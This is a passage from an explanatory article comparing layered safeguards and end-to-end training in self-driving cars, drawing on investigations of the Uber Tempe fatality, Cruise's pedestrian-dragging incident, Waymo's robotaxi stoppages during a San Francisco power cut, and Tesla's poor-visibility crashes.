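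Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, agrees with Waymo about black boxes. She told Observer during the summer that a network that turns sensor data directly into actions is not enough, however much data it trains on. She thinks a safe system must be end-to-end but its own reasoning must be verifiable by engineers, whereas Waymo puts at least part of its verification in a separate layer. Waabi has less evidence from the road than Waymo so far. Its trucks have run without a driver on a closed course but still carry safety drivers on public roads, where the company plans to launch driverless trucks in early 2027.

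The most direct reply to the post came from Pierre Ferragu, a financial analyst at New Street Research who recommends buying Tesla shares. He accused Waymo of "cognitive dissonance", as Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock’s 3-Week Rally Faces A Test* reports. He argued that Waymo cites 200 million miles as proof that its own system is safe, yet will not accept statistics as a reason to trust a black box.

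The two positions are compatible. A long record is good evidence about the system that produced it, whether or not anyone understands how that system works. If Tesla's robotaxis drove 200 million miles without supervision and with very few injuries, Waymo would have little reason to dismiss the result. A record is less useful before a fleet has driven that far, or after an update has changed how it drives. Developers then need other evidence, and a separate check with known limits can supply some of it. Waymo also has to show that its older miles are still relevant each time it replaces a large part of its driving system.

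## Accidents and stoppages traced to how layers interacted

A detailed investigation of one event can show which part of a controller acted, when, and what data it received, while crash rates for whole fleets cannot isolate the effect of an override. Official filings and reports make such an investigation possible for a death in Arizona in 2018, a serious injury in San Francisco in 2023 and an evening in December 2025 when robotaxis blocked streets there.

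### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph under Uber's driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

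| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
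| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never labelled her as one. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It predicted that she would either stay still or follow the next lane like other traffic. The designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

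In this crash, an interface clearly lost information that the decision needed. Uber limited automated braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. At the recorded speeds, a car braking within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough distance to stop.

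By 1.2 seconds before impact, only braking harder than the software's limits allowed could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second in such emergencies, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within those limits after that second, the software would only slow it gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

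Removing the one-second wait alone would have helped little. Under the same braking limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph, assuming she was still in the car's path.

Volvo's factory emergency braking was a separate override, but it switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. In Volvo's later simulations, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, mostly by giving her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations probably overstate the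 system's performance, because they assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking.

Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. She was looking down towards her phone, where her account was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before impact. The software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as one of the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

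The crash is poor evidence against layering itself, because Uber had removed one layer and made another wait for a person who was not watching. The two braking systems were difficult to combine, but Uber later changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on priority rules so that both could run together.

A jointly trained policy could plausibly have predicted the woman's path better, because a network that receives a sequence of sensor readings need not discard her movement when her label changes. It would still have needed training examples of people crossing mid-block at night, and Uber could have put the same delay between that network and the brakes. Uber also improved its modular software without joint training, by changing it to keep an object's history when the label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began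 braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

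| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | On the road | In the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The pedestrian is crossing against the signal | Predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on converging paths | Predicts both paths but does not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Continues at about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Last moment at which braking could have avoided her |
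| −0.25 | | Brakes and steers for an unidentified obstacle |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | The car moves forward, dragging her | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | | Detects a wheel fault and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pointing out that the car accelerated while a pedestrian was in the crosswalk ahead and did not treat her collision with the Nissan as a warning. Both agree that the car could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. That left very little margin, but reacting earlier to the Nissan's collision would have provided more.

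The dragging had a different cause, a collision detector that wrongly located the pedestrian at the side of the car. After any impact, this detector took control from the normal planner and selected a response based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was to stop and stay there. After a side impact, it was to pull over to the outermost lane. The detector worked out the location from object tracking just before impact, when the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar. Only a raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane, so the detector placed her at the side and triggered the pull-over response.

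Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, and the rule for side impacts worked as designed, but on two pieces of false information.

The detector treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the failure to identify the obstacle as a person did not affect the choice of response. This sensibly guarded against misclassification, but the detector had no similar protection against an error in position. It also relied on the same tracking as the driving software, so the override had the same weakness that had made it necessary.

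The fallback was also partly to blame. Companies pull a car over to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane is usually safer after a scrape with another vehicle, but it is dangerous if someone may be under the wheels. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should not have moved without at least their approval.

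According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and stated that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary in this crash. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, when Cruise no longer had any automated cars on public roads.

Joint training probably would not have prevented the dragging. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, so a network using its images would have had the necessary information, but ordinary driving recordings contain almost no such cases. Developers who thought of simulating them could also write a rule to stay still after a possible collision with a person, and the rule would be easier to test.

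### The wheel monitor that stopped the car

A different override limited the harm. Cruise's cars continuously checked for malfunctions and stopped if they found a serious one. As the trapped pedestrian resisted the car's movement, the left rear wheel began to rotate differently from the others. The monitor detected this 5.8 seconds after impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

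The vehicle's data document this intervention unusually well. The override ended the manoeuvre after 20 feet, which may have spared the pedestrian up to 80 feet more. It could intervene because it used wheel speeds and, unlike the collision detector, did not depend on whether the cameras or lidar had located her.

The monitor was nevertheless a crude safeguard. Its designers meant it to detect mechanical and software faults, and it never identified a person under the car. The car moved for about four seconds before the monitor reacted, then slowed gradually instead of braking hard. A less severe obstruction might not have triggered the monitor. Successful overrides seldom receive this much scrutiny because a prevented crash usually prompts no investigation, and this one is on record only because the car had already hurt someone.

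### Waymo's stalled cars

Stopping a car can also create danger. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume*, from an earlier investigation of Cruise, noted that cars that brake too hard or become immobilised can raise the risk of a crash. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to continue, a check the company had introduced out of caution during its early deployment. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account.

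| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
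| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops. Waymo warns that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so it overstates the problem at dark signals. The city counted 42 separate incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday, but the count of 42 is probably too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

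The fault was in the fallback. As far as these accounts show, the cars generally recognised the dark signals correctly, but a car that had asked for confirmation waited where it was until someone answered. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, each car soon moves on. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, even if staff answer every request correctly.

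The problem resembles the dependence between detectors in glare. Waymo's cars needed help for the same reason at the same time, so a safeguard that was adequate for each car failed for the fleet. The stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving some cars before others, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

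Emergency services also had to wait for human help. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA reports similar trouble during an emergency in June 2025, so Waymo had some warning that its support could fall behind. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That fairly describes the staffing and the slow response, but the software also contained the rule that made cars wait.

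Joint training would not have solved this problem. In the same month, Waymo described a task policy that it trains end to end, and that policy handled the dark signals themselves with little trouble. A more capable policy might request help less often, but in any fleet whose cars wait for a person, a queue can form when enough cars request help at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests and operate with less input from remote staff. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff had stopped a car from making a mistake, and neither of Waymo's accounts includes that figure.

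### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

An end-to-end system can also fail because of how its safeguards interact. In several of the poor-visibility Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, Full Self-Driving never detected or lost track of the vehicle ahead, and its visibility monitor did not warn the driver in time.

As in Uber's car, the final safeguard was a person, and the software gave that person too little warning. But the two systems missed the hazards in different ways. Uber's sensors had detected the woman, but the software lost the record of her movement as it relabelled her. Passing more information from perception to planning could have fixed that. Better training could help Tesla's network only if the vehicle it missed was still faintly visible in the images.

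A separate software check would help only if it did not depend on the same images. A radar connected to the brakes might detect a vehicle that the cameras had missed, much as the wheel monitor in Cruise's car responded to a person the other sensors had lost track of. The visibility monitor could also slow the car when the images deteriorate, instead of only warning the driver, but it would have to detect the deterioration in time.

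NHTSA was still gathering data in July 2026. Its findings so far document failures of perception and warning but do not show that joint training caused them. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code only in early 2024, so any earlier crashes would involve a different design. A modular car with the same cameras could also have missed the vehicles ahead. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to run each crash's recorded images through both kinds of software and check whether either detected the hazard in time to brake.
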